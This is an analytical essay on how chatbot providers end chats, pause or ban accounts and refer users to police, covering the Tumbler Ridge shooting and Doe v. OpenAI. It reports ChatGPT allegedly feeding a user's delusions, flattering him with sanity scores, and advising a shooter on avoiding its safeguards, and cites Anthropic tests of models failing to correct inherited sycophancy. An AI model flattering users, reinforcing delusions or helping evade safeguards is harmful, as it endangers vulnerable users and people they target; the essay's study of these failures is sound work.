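Flags that are right a third of the time may be accurate enough for closing a chat, since the user can start a new one in seconds, though that is a poor record for imposing a penalty. For example, if wrongly ending a chat does 2 units of harm and rightly ending one does 10 units of good, the provider should end flagged chats when more than 2/12 of its flags, or about 17%, are right.

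Pausing an account only after several endings would protect most people from mistakes, but not those whose harmless chats repeatedly set off the detector. Suppose that each of 800 million harmless users has 30 chats in the period that OpenAI counts, that ChatGPT wrongly ends one chat in 10,000, and that three endings lead to a pause. If the errors were independent, only about three users would have their accounts wrongly paused. But a crime novelist's chats resemble one another, so the detector may make the same mistake repeatedly. If each chat has a 20% chance of setting it off, the novelist has a 96% chance of a pause. Counting endings doesn't filter out these systematic mistakes, so somebody at OpenAI should read the chats before the company pauses an account.

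### Staying with a dangerous person, or leaving

Anthropic and OpenAI agree more often than you would expect from their rules. The table compares Anthropic's August 2025 instructions with OpenAI's October 2026 announcement and how OpenAI trains its models to respond to suicidal users.

| The user | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| is acutely suicidal and threatens nobody else | stays | stays and points to help |
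| is repeatedly cruel to the model for no purpose | may end the chat | has no such rule in the October announcement |
| keeps asking for help with mass violence after refusals, with no sign of acting soon | may end the chat | will be able to end the chat |
| seems about to attack someone | stays | will be able to end the chat |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules conflict when a user seems about to attack someone. Under Anthropic's rule, Claude may leave a user who keeps asking for attack information but has to stay once that user seems ready to act on it. This is easier to understand given that Claude can refuse to provide the information without closing the chat. Closing it would only remove the rest of the conversation, which may be the only one at that moment in which anyone is asking the person to wait.

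Keeping the chat open also lets the company see signs of danger. A person who keeps writing may name a target, a place or a time, which could give a reviewer something specific enough to take to the police. If the chat closes, the person may say the same things on another company's service, or tell no one.

The clinical support for staying in the chat is stronger for suicide than for violence. Anthropic's clinical reasoning for staying comes from a protocol about suicide and self-harm. Listening might calm a man who feels humiliated by his former manager, but it might also strengthen his grievance by letting him repeat it to a patient listener.

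Staying helps only if the model is good at it, and the outside evidence on that is mixed. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude with accounts that represented users aged 13 to 17. When testers signalled a crisis or self-harm, Claude offered crisis resources, including a way to call or text the 988 line directly, and it held firm when they pushed back or tried to change the subject. But Common Sense Media also found that Claude could not reliably judge when to give information, when to listen and when to refer someone elsewhere. It advised teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support at all. (Anthropic requires users to be 18 or older.)

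OpenAI's best argument is that the potential victim is not in the chat and never agreed to the risk. Any harm from ending a chat with a suicidal user falls on the person the provider wants to protect. Ending a chat with a would-be attacker may protect someone else, so greater harm to the user is easier to justify. Marek's manager, for example, would probably not want a chatbot to talk with Marek all night about his grievance, even politely.

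Closing the chat also limits how often someone can try. If a model handles each dangerous request safely 99% of the time, someone who makes 100 such requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one bad answer. Suppose ChatGPT ended each chat after five requests and OpenAI paused the account after the third ending. The person would get only 15 requests, and the chance would fall to 14%. Most of this benefit depends on the pause, because without it the person could open 20 chats and make all 100 requests.

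Each ended chat also leaves a record that is easier to interpret than many flagged messages, and OpenAI could use these records to decide which accounts a person should look at first. But ChatGPT could log the same event and send the case for review without ending the chat.

The choice between the rules therefore depends largely on whether talking to a chatbot calms people who are thinking about violence or makes them more fixated on it. Neither company seems to have published evidence on this. OpenAI could collect some without experimenting on people in danger, by comparing users who scored just above the cutoff for ending a chat with users who scored just below it. The two groups should be very similar except that one had their chats ended. If the users in that group came back calmer or moved on to other subjects, the case for ending chats would be much stronger than it is now.

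Anthropic's rule seems safer for ambiguous cases such as Marek's remark about his old manager. The remark could be a threat, a sign that he is suicidal, or both, since some attackers also intend to die. Closing the chat would do the most harm if he is suicidal. If he is planning an attack, keeping it open does little harm as long as the model refuses to help and a person at the company reads what he wrote.

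### Why a fresh start can help

Ending a chat also clears away the model's own mistakes if the user then opens a new chat. Neither company gives this as its main reason.

Those mistakes matter because the model writes each reply to fit the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If the model told Marek at 9:10 p.m. that his colleagues' behaviour did sound coordinated, that reply is still part of the conversation at 11:30. To correct the mistake, the model would have to contradict a page of its own writing, so the consistent thing to do is to agree again.

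Anthropic measured this effect in December 2025 with a technique called prefilling. It used real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared through its feedback button. Older Claude models had written the replies, some of them poor. A newer model then had to continue each conversation from the middle, with the old replies presented as its own, a task Anthropic compares to "steering a ship that's already moving".

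| Model | Appropriate replies to single messages with clear risk | Appropriate behaviour in multi-turn scenarios | Appropriate behaviour when continuing an older model's chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 responded well to a single alarming message but badly when it took over a conversation that had already gone wrong. A reset could make a large difference for a model like that. Opus 4.5 did slightly better when taking over such conversations than in the multi-turn scenarios, so a bad history may have barely affected it. However, the three tests used different conversations, and differences in difficulty may explain part of any gap in the results. Anthropic also ran the tests without the standing instructions Claude receives on Claude.ai, so the live product may behave differently.

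The results were the opposite for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. When Anthropic had its models continue a broad set of older chats in which Claude might have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 did so 16.5% of the time, and Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, 37%. But the same three models did well in simulated conversations that they handled from the beginning, scoring 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of delusions (lower is better).

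A reset suits a model that rarely flatters people in conversations it handles from the start but seldom stops once it inherits a flattering one. This matters most for people who are losing touch with reality, because agreement feeds their delusions. But Anthropic did not select the older chats for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction, and the 10% figure may exaggerate the problem.

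Training can also provide the same benefit. Anthropic attributes Haiku's better result to training that emphasised pushing back, which testers sometimes found excessive. The company reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5 and thinks this probably explains that model's low score. A provider that wants a warm model may therefore need resets more than one that accepts a blunter model. Anthropic has since released newer models, which may recover better or worse.

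A reset also has a serious drawback, because it deletes the warning signs along with the mistakes. In a new chat, Marek's question about his medicines looks ordinary again, and the model may simply answer it. So a reset helps when the danger is clear from the next message alone, as it was with the single messages in Anthropic's test, but can do harm when only the earlier turns reveal it.

The remedy for this is to carry only the warning into the new chat. OpenAI's safety summaries could do that, since a note that Marek mentioned suicide would not include the model's earlier agreement about his colleagues. Without such a note, anyone who wants to continue can largely undo the remedy by starting a new chat.

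Ordinary memory features can also undermine the reset. If the chatbot has stored the claim that Marek's colleagues are watching his house, it may treat this as a fact about him in the new chat. Claude's branching has a similar weakness, because a user who edits the last message before the chat closed keeps every earlier turn, and with them almost all of the dangerous conversation. Branching from 8:30 p.m. instead gives the user something much closer to a fresh start.

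A company could test this by giving a model the same final message in three versions: with the full chat, with no earlier turns, and with a short factual note. If the note worked best, providers would have good reason to routinely reset long, troubled chats.

### Should a chatbot hang up?

Neither company's rule is aimed at a third group, people whose chats are feeding a delusion or a dependence on the chatbot but who threaten nobody. In an October 2025 *MIT Technology Review* article, *Why AI should be able to "hang up" on you*, the journalist James O'Donnell argued that chatbots' endless, agreeable text can deepen delusions and worsen crises, and that companies should be willing to cut off people who show signs of harmful use. Companies prefer to redirect such users, but redirection often fails. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep people talking.

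In the same article, Giada Pistilli, then chief ethicist at the AI company Hugging Face, raised the main objection when she warned that abruptly stopping a conversation can itself be dangerous if the person has become dependent on it or formed an extreme bond. The ChatGPT users who felt they had lost a partner when GPT-5 arrived could feel a similar loss when a chat is closed.

People in crisis may also take it personally when a chatbot ends the conversation, especially if they turned to it because they were afraid of burdening others. If it does so as soon as they describe how bad things are, they may conclude that they are too much even for a machine. They could then be less willing to tell a friend or a doctor.

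Ending a chat can also reinforce a delusion. A man who believes that his former colleagues are watching him could easily take the chat's sudden end as proof that they have reached the chatbot too. A plain explanation might prevent this, but he may not believe it. But leaving the chat open is risky too, because every further hour of agreement strengthens his belief.

Even crisis lines end some calls, so fear of abandonment doesn't rule out ending a conversation, but it does make the manner and timing important. A chatbot that says why it is stopping, gives a helpline number and asks whether anyone is at home leaves the person with somewhere to turn for help, whereas a sudden notice that the chat is over does not.

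Timing may matter even more. At 9 p.m., Marek believes that his colleagues are conspiring against him but has not mentioned death. Ending the chat then would interrupt the delusion and do fairly little harm. By 11:30 p.m., ending it could leave a suicidal man alone. Anthropic's rule, which makes ending the chat a last resort after repeated failures, suits a feature that protects the model from abuse. In a delusional chat, the rule would end the conversation too late, after the model has already agreed many times and when the person may be in crisis.

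An early reset also need not take away what the person came for. ChatGPT could tell Marek that the conversation has drifted far from his letter and offer to continue the letter in a new chat, with the latest draft copied over and the speculation about his colleagues left out. He might refuse, or paste the speculation back in. But he would be much less likely to feel rejected by the offer than by a locked chat, and it would delay a harmless user only for a moment.

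Dependent users may want to stop chatting and find that they can't. Claude's willingness to close a chat on request could help a little, since someone who has promised themselves to be in bed by midnight can ask Claude to end the chat before they send another message. This works only if they still want to stop at that moment, and they can open another chat straight afterwards.

Break reminders, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in August 2025, are milder than any of these. During a long session, users see a message suggesting a break, which they can dismiss and keep chatting. Session length is enough to trigger the reminder, so providers don't need to read the chat or judge the user's state of mind. They can therefore show it to everyone, including the many people who talk for hours about harmless things.

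The people most absorbed in a conversation are probably also the most likely to dismiss the reminder. If they accept it, they have time to sleep or call someone, but the transcript is unchanged when they return, and the model still reads its old mistakes. If Marek takes a ten-minute break at 9 p.m. and returns to the same chat, he may be calmer, but the transcript will still show the model agreeing with him.

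## Banning an account: the Tumbler Ridge case

A ban takes away all of a person's chats, including the ones about homework or recipes. OpenAI says it has zero tolerance for people who use its tools to assist in violence. In June 2025 it banned a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, but did not tell the police, and eight months later she killed eight people.

### From the flag to the attack

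Most of what OpenAI has acknowledged about the ban is in a letter of 26 February 2026 from its vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then assessed whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They found a violation, and the company closed the account, but they did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral.

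The Wall Street Journal reported that she had described scenarios involving gun violence, and that staff debated alerting the police but decided against it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) repeats this from a TechCrunch article.

She kept using ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but it missed her. The company found the second account only after the shooter's name became public, and then passed it to the police.

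On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Another 27 people were injured, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

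Two weeks after the attack, Canadian ministers met with OpenAI and pressed it to change. In her letter, O'Leary promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on how sensitive the automatic detectors are. She also admitted that OpenAI would have referred the June account to the police under its newer rules.

In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a letter to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

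OpenAI admits that it banned her, didn't call the police, missed the second account and would decide differently today. It denies that the law required it to call anyone.

### How OpenAI decides whom to ban and whom to report

OpenAI described its enforcement process in April 2026. Automated systems scan what people write and how they behave on the service, using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and file matching against known prohibited files. When a system flags a chat or an account, a trained reviewer reads the material in context. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, escalate the case for closer review or find that the user broke the rules.

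If the offence is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI disables the account and tries to stop the person from using any other. The user can appeal. A much smaller group of cases with signs of serious real-world harm goes to an in-depth investigation. Staff rate the risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

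A reviewer deciding on a ban judges what the person has already done, and the evidence is in the chat. A referral depends on predicting what the person will do next, which is much harder from a transcript, and many people who deserve a ban will never attack anyone.

OpenAI has loosened its test for referrals. O'Leary wrote that the company made the change after working with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts, because someone planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing to a chatbot. Marek hints at a target when he says his old manager "will be sorry", but he gives no means or date, so a reviewer would probably have set the case aside under the earlier test. Under the newer one, the rest of his conversation that evening could be enough to prompt a closer look.

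The test still includes the word "imminent," which fits the Tumbler Ridge case badly. The attack came eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have been right that nothing was about to happen in June 2025. If OpenAI would now report the same account, its staff must be interpreting "imminent" loosely or finding the same evidence more alarming. Either way, a test based on imminence is likely to miss people whose plans form over months.

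Sixteen days after the attack, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had adopted the new criteria "several months" earlier, so it seems to have loosened its test after the ban but before the shooting. If reviewers had rechecked recent bans against the new criteria, they could have reported this account before the attack. O'Leary did not mention any such review.

A review like that would take fairly little work if it covered only the cases in which staff had already considered a referral. OpenAI would have to keep banned users' conversations for longer, which is a real loss of privacy, but a small one compared with reading more of everyone's chats.

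### What the plaintiffs allege, and where the lawsuits stand

Families of people killed or injured in the attack filed seven suits against OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 April 2026. They allege that the company was negligent because it failed to report an account flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". They also allege that ChatGPT was a defective product because it did not challenge the shooter or direct her to real-world help (Michigan Public, 2026).

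Survivors filed 30 more suits in early September. Their central argument, according to The New York Times (2026), is that OpenAI should have notified the police when it shut the account down. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* put the total at 37 claims.

The September suits also contain a more damaging allegation about who made the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI employees recommended alerting the police and that the global affairs team, led by political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled them. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, a looser referral test would not have helped much, because the staff had already reached the right answer. The remedy would be to keep people responsible for the company's image out of such decisions.

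Eby blamed the new suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). On 21 September the province announced its own suit. Niki Sharma, the attorney general at the time, said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026).

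OpenAI wants the cases out of California, arguing that the victims, police officers, mental health providers and school officials are all in British Columbia, beyond the reach of a Californian court's subpoenas. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) quotes the company as saying the suits will overlap with Canada's "ongoing examination of its own institutions and policy choices". This suggests OpenAI may also argue in its defence that other institutions had chances to intervene.

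OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss by mid-September, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. In a dismissal motion that Bot Mutiny covered in December, OpenAI argues that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person.

This argument is compatible with O'Leary's letter, since a company can choose to do something the law doesn't require. But under it, the public depends on a voluntary practice that OpenAI could narrow again at any time. If the plaintiffs win on this point, every chatbot provider will have a strong legal reason to report more people, including many who are harmless.

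On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal the shooter's conversations in full. OpenAI and Altman had cited the police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications. Corley noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She allowed redactions of guidance on making weapons and references to third parties, and ordered the plaintiffs to file the complaints publicly on 8 December. The parties still have to settle what happens to the complete chat logs.

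In Corley's view, a central issue is how ChatGPT replied to a user who said she was under age and had mental health problems. As of early December, no court had decided whether OpenAI was negligent, and whether the cases belong in California was still unsettled.

### What the ban did and didn't do

A ban is supposed to stop the product from helping a dangerous person. In this case, it at most interrupted that help, because she returned to the product.

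OpenAI had not connected her second account to the first, so what its reviewers had learned in June could not affect how anyone treated the new one. An unlinked account hides the user's whole history from the company, including that it once considered calling the police, much as a new chat hides earlier turns from the model. Safety summaries would not have solved this problem, since they carry warnings only between chats on the same account.

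Better matching would help, but to recognise a banned person reliably, OpenAI would have to collect more identifying information about everybody, and it would sometimes mistake relatives who share a device for the banned user. Social platforms have struggled for years with banned users who return. OpenAI could reduce the burden by matching most aggressively for the small group whose cases reached an in-depth investigation, and O'Leary promised to prioritise the "highest risk offenders".

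Another problem with the ban was that it notified only the user. OpenAI says it handles most bans for violence directly with the user, making clear that they have crossed a line. That may be enough for someone who was venting or testing the model. But it shows someone with a real plan that the company has noticed and that they need to be more careful, without alerting parents, teachers or police.

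OpenAI has since filled part of this gap for teenagers. Since July 2026, it has alerted parents if it deactivates their child's account over violence, but only if the family has linked their accounts, as Bot Mutiny reported. It is working on similar alerts for temporary pauses. No such alert existed in June 2025, because OpenAI only introduced parental controls that autumn. A parent may be among the people in danger, as the deaths at home in Tumbler Ridge show, so alerting parents cannot always replace alerting the police.

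### 1,800 refusals and a move to another chatbot

Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI defended the chatbot itself by telling the court that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The company also disputes the plaintiffs' claim that updates in the autumn of 2025 made violent content easier for her to get. It says that after a series of safe completions, she wrote that she disliked the newer versions and would use another company's AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

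The plaintiffs, by contrast, say the chatbot failed to challenge her or point her to help. OpenAI accuses them of quoting the conversations selectively. Mother Jones, an American magazine, has reported that ChatGPT praised a weapon part she had made and advised her on avoiding its safeguards.

Both accounts could be accurate, as in the Raine case, because a count of refusals doesn't show how many harmful requests ChatGPT answered. If it refused 99% of the requests it should have refused, 1,800 refusals would mean about 18 harmful answers. If it refused 95%, there would be about 95 harmful answers. As TechCrunch pointed out, OpenAI is not necessarily denying the specific replies that the plaintiffs object to. The public versions of the complaints should let readers check some of this, whereas nobody outside the Raine case can yet check its transcripts.

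The large number of refusals also supports the plaintiffs' case. Over a full year, 1,800 refusals average about five a day. Some may not have concerned violence, but a human reviewer should look at anyone who triggers the safeguards that often. OpenAI presents the total as proof that the model behaved well, but it is equally good evidence that the model kept refusing long after the company should have taken stronger action.

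The drop of more than 90% deserves more attention than it has had. It followed updates in the autumn, after the June ban, so it must have happened on the second account. If OpenAI's figures are right, cautious replies drove her away from ChatGPT after the ban had failed to do so.

That fall shows only that she used ChatGPT less, not that safe completion succeeded. A user who sends 200 messages a day would still send up to 20 after such a fall. If she moved to another chatbot, the second company would have started without knowing about the ban or the refusals. There seems to be no public information on whether she moved or how another model responded to her.

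Displacement can turn a ban from a benefit into a harm. Suppose that a ban does 10 units of good if the person stops using chatbots altogether and none if they continue under another account or with another company. Suppose also that losing sight of them costs 3 units either way. If e is the chance that they continue, the ban is worth

(1 − e) × 10 − 3.

If the chance e that a banned person opens another account is 50%, the ban is worth 2 units. At 70% it is worth nothing, and above that it does harm. A provider can't know e for a particular person, but someone who has already opened a second account has shown that e is high.

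Providers could warn one another about people they ban for violence, though OpenAI's published process includes no such step. One good reason to be wary of this is that a crime novelist whom one company bans by mistake would lose access to every major chatbot at once, possibly without learning why. A narrower arrangement might cover only people whom a provider has already referred to the police, but it would not have covered Van Rootselaar, because OpenAI never referred her.

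### Is a ban without a referral the worst choice?

The reviewers in June 2025 had four main choices. The Tumbler Ridge case can make banning someone without telling the police seem to combine the disadvantages of every option.

| Choice | The user's access | What OpenAI can still see | Who is warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | continues | later chats | nobody |
| Ban only | ends, unless she returns | nothing, unless it finds a new account | nobody |
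| Refer only | continues | later chats | the police |
| Ban and refer | ends, unless she returns | nothing, unless it finds a new account | the police |

A ban on its own is the only option that leaves both the provider and the police without information about what happens next. The company knows the most about the person when it bans the account, and a ban alone wastes that knowledge.

But access to later chats helps only if someone reads them. OpenAI had the second account's conversations on its own systems and still did not learn who was writing them until after the attack. If OpenAI had done nothing in June, the outcome might have been the same, and the company would also have been at fault for continuing to serve someone it had identified as a risk.

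There is a better argument for keeping the account open after a referral, because new messages could give the police the detail they need. But this would turn the chatbot into a means of surveillance, and if an attack followed, OpenAI would have to explain why it had knowingly let the person keep using the chatbot.

The stronger objection is that most banned users should not be referred. Suppose OpenAI bans 10,000 accounts a quarter for violent content, and ten of those users would go on to attack somebody. If it referred them all, only one referral in 1,000 would involve a future attacker. If it referred only the 200 cases that reviewers found most worrying, and these included six of the ten, 3% of referrals would involve a future attacker.

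If a correct referral does 100 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm, the rule for when to act gives a threshold of 1/101, or about 1%. That justifies referring the 200 but not all 10,000.

Whether to loosen the test depends on the extra referrals it would add. Suppose OpenAI refers 500 people instead of 200 and catches eight future attackers instead of six. Overall, 1.6% of its referrals are right, which is still above the threshold. But only two of the extra 300 referrals, or 0.7%, are right, which is below it. The change would be worth making only if the good a rightful referral did was more than about 150 times the harm a wrongful one did. With eight people dead in Tumbler Ridge, many would accept that ratio. Others would point out that police can respond to a referral and still fail to prevent an attack, which lowers the good it does.

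The decision looks easier in hindsight than it was. The public knows about the one banned user who became a killer, but only OpenAI can see the other users whose conversations looked equally alarming in June 2025 and who hurt nobody.

When a user falls just short of the threshold for a police referral, the company has gentler options. Reviewers could set a date to look at the case again, search harder for new accounts and, if the user is a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, alert the parent. Each of these would frighten a harmless person less than a police visit, and someone would still be paying attention to the user. For borderline cases, a ban with follow-up seems a better default than either an automatic referral or a ban with no follow-up.

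### What a referral can cost

A police visit may be the right response to a dangerous situation. Officers can find out whether there are weapons in the house, speak to the family and bring in a mental health team, none of which a chatbot can do.

The same visit could go badly for a distressed young person who has written violent things without meaning them. Officers at the door may humiliate them in front of their family or convince them that asking for help leads to punishment. If they are suicidal as well as angry, a frightening encounter could make the night more dangerous. A surprise visit would be especially risky for Marek, because he already believes that people are watching his house.

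Police referrals may also discourage other users from writing down their dark thoughts, for fear of a police visit. Those users would lose whatever relief the conversation gave them, and OpenAI would no longer see the warning signs its system depends on. Clear public criteria for referrals might limit this, because people with suicidal thoughts but no wish to hurt others could see that the test for violence doesn't apply to them.

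OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, which is just over two a day, or roughly one for every 4.5 million of its more than 900 million weekly users. The company says "these referrals are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell how much the looser test increased the number.

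The company supported its claim with links to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accuse the farmer of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

The farmer was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody. Demirel (2026), in *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi*, reports that he was freed because of delays in the investigation, so his release does not by itself show that the case was a false alarm. He now wears an electronic tag and may not approach his son. The dates put his arrest at about 20 June, so the referral must have come before the third quarter and cannot be one of the 200.

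His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. That would be a serious omission, because the replies could show whether the man was writing fiction or working himself up, and whether the chatbot encouraged him. Brazilian experts in Diniz (2026), *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, also say investigators need the full conversation. The police need that context at least as much as OpenAI's own reviewers, who read flagged messages in context for the same reason.

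If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life, and 54 days in custody is a small harm by comparison. But if it is false, a man lost nearly two months of freedom and contact with his son because of half a conversation. One disputed arrest is little evidence of how often referrals are right.

OpenAI's first Community Safety Report could help, though Rijo notes that the company has not promised to publish referrals by country or the number of bans. The best test of the June 2025 decision would be how many people OpenAI considered referring, banned without a referral, and later learned had hurt someone.

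## Reversing a suspension: the case of Doe v. OpenAI

The user banned in the Tumbler Ridge case came back through a second account. In another case from the same summer, OpenAI itself lifted a ban one day after imposing it. A woman suing under the name Jane Doe says the man who got his account back was stalking her, and that OpenAI did nothing when she reported him.

Most of what the public knows comes from Doe's *Complaint*, which her lawyers filed in San Francisco on 9 April 2026. They had not seen the man's chats and worked mainly from emails between him and OpenAI that he had copied to Doe, and from reports that ChatGPT had written for him. The quoted emails are fairly strong evidence, but the *Complaint*'s claims about what OpenAI's staff saw inside the account are mostly inference.

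### One day without ChatGPT

The user is a 53-year-old entrepreneur and Doe's former boyfriend. Doe alleges that months of heavy use convinced him he had invented a cure for sleep apnoea, and that ChatGPT told him powerful people were watching him. When she urged him to see a mental health professional in July 2025, he replied that ChatGPT scored him "a level 10 in sanity". She also alleges that ChatGPT wrote dozens of pseudo-clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. One gave him an integrity score of 96% and gave her 26%.

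Around 28 August 2025, OpenAI emailed him that it was deactivating his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed immediately. Later that day OpenAI rejected the appeal, saying it had carefully reviewed the account and would not consider further requests. The next day it wrote, "We have determined that we incorrectly deactivated your account access," apologised and restored his access.

Doe alleges that a human member of the safety team made this last decision, although the email is signed only "The OpenAI team". She also alleges that the account contained a chat titled "Violence list expansion" when it was reviewed. Her evidence for the title is a screenshot the man sent her around 25 September, four weeks after the restoration, so the chat may not have existed when OpenAI reviewed the account.

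OpenAI soon had other reasons to review the man's account again. His Pro subscription had not been restored, so he complained to the Trust and Safety team and included a link to a ChatGPT report that gave Doe's full name and a score for her. The team answered with advice about logging in. He replied that this was "a matter of life or death" and that he was writing 215 scientific papers, so fast that he could not read them. According to Doe, OpenAI then restored his Pro access too.

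Doe reported him on 13 November. Over the next eight weeks, she says, he left her threatening voicemails, used ChatGPT to encode a death threat and texted her, "Who is going to kill you?" Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial. On 8 April it ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him from jail to a mental health facility.

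In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was reviewing the lawsuit, had "identified and suspended relevant user accounts" and had kept improving how ChatGPT responds to distress. The statement did not explain why OpenAI had restored the account in August.

### What the reviewer may have got right

OpenAI had deactivated the account over weapons that can kill many people, but nothing Doe quotes shows that the man was trying to make one. His files were mostly about breathing, including a claim that hundreds of millions of fetuses suffocate every night. Restoring the account was therefore less clearly a failure than later events make it look.

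Doe's lawyers point to another chat title, "Fetal suffocation calculation", as a sign of violence. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh suggests the title probably refers to the man's theory that mothers' sleep apnoea deprives fetuses of oxygen, though he calls this guesswork. An automatic detector might well mistake such calculations for plans to kill people. OpenAI has not said publicly which chats triggered its detector.

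If that is what happened, a reviewer who looked for weapons correctly found none, but the man could still have been delusional and fixated on a real woman. Doe's lawyers argue that his arrest proved the original deactivation correct. But bomb threats and assault are not evidence of a mass-casualty weapon, and they suggest that he was dangerous in a different way from the one OpenAI had flagged.

A reviewer therefore needs to decide separately whether the user broke the rule named in the flag and whether anything else in the account calls for action. It is unclear how far OpenAI's reviewers looked beyond the flagged activity in this case.

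A permanent ban would probably have helped Doe only partly. In her November report, she wrote that the harassment had been going on for seven months, so it began well before OpenAI restored the account. The man could also leave voicemails without a chatbot. But he allegedly used ChatGPT to produce many official-looking documents about her, and a ban might have stopped that unless he found another service.

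### The court order

The day after filing the suit, Doe's lawyers asked for an emergency order. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026) requested that OpenAI block the man, check for new accounts, tell Doe if he tried to return, warn the police and other potential victims of any threat, and hand over his chat logs. OpenAI had already agreed to suspend his accounts and take some steps against new ones, "pending a full review". Hoodline (2026) reported that J. Eli Wade-Scott, one of Doe's lawyers, warned that OpenAI could easily reverse such interim steps, which was a reasonable worry after what happened in August.

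On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give the chat logs to Doe's lawyers by 17 April (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). The reported terms did not require OpenAI to warn anyone else.

OpenAI told the court that the order might violate the user's right to free speech. It cited *Packingham v. North Carolina*, a 2017 decision in which the US Supreme Court struck down a law that barred registered sex offenders from social media. Volokh agreed that there was a serious problem. He argued that OpenAI may cut off a customer on its own initiative, but a court order is an act of the state, and this one affected a man who was not a party to the case and had no chance to object. He accepted that an emergency order might still be justified, especially if another court had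 found that the person had committed a crime and was seriously unwell.

The order was far narrower than the North Carolina law. It covered one man and one company's service for about three weeks, and OpenAI had already locked him out, so the order mainly kept the company from restoring his access. But a narrow order can still be unfair to someone who had no say in it. The court could have notified him and let him ask for limited access. Since a criminal court had found him incompetent, he might also have needed someone to speak for him.

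There seems to be no public report of what happened at the 6 May hearing. It is also unclear whether Doe's case has joined the coordinated ChatGPT lawsuits in San Francisco, which MLex says are about suicide and self-harm.

The decision-maker did not hear from everyone affected at any stage. OpenAI heard from the user in August but not from Doe, and when the court heard from Doe and OpenAI in April, it did not hear from the user.

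### Why an appeal can free the wrong person

Appeals reduce the number of harmless people a provider locks out, but they also increase the number of dangerous people who regain access.

Suppose 1,000 banned users all appeal, and the reviewer correctly judges 90% of the harmless users and 90% of the dangerous ones. The results depend on what share of the original bans were correct.

| Share of bans that were right | Harmless users restored | Dangerous users restored | Share of restored users who are dangerous |
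|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 792 | 12 | 1.5% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| 95% | 45 | 95 | 68% |

The more accurate the original bans are, the more likely a successful appeal is to reinstate someone who was rightly banned. This is the base-rate problem in reverse, because few of the people appealing are harmless. Appeals are still worth having in the last row, where they reinstate 45 of the 50 people the provider wrongly banned. But the provider should not treat a successful appeal as proof that the user is safe.

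It could require two reviewers to agree before restoring an account. If their errors were independent, the last row would change to about 40 harmless and 10 dangerous users restored, and about five more harmless people would stay locked out. But reviewers who read the same short excerpt will often make the same mistake, so the second reviewer should see more of the account.

In Doe's case, OpenAI reached opposite conclusions about the same appeal within about a day, which was a good reason for a third, slower review.

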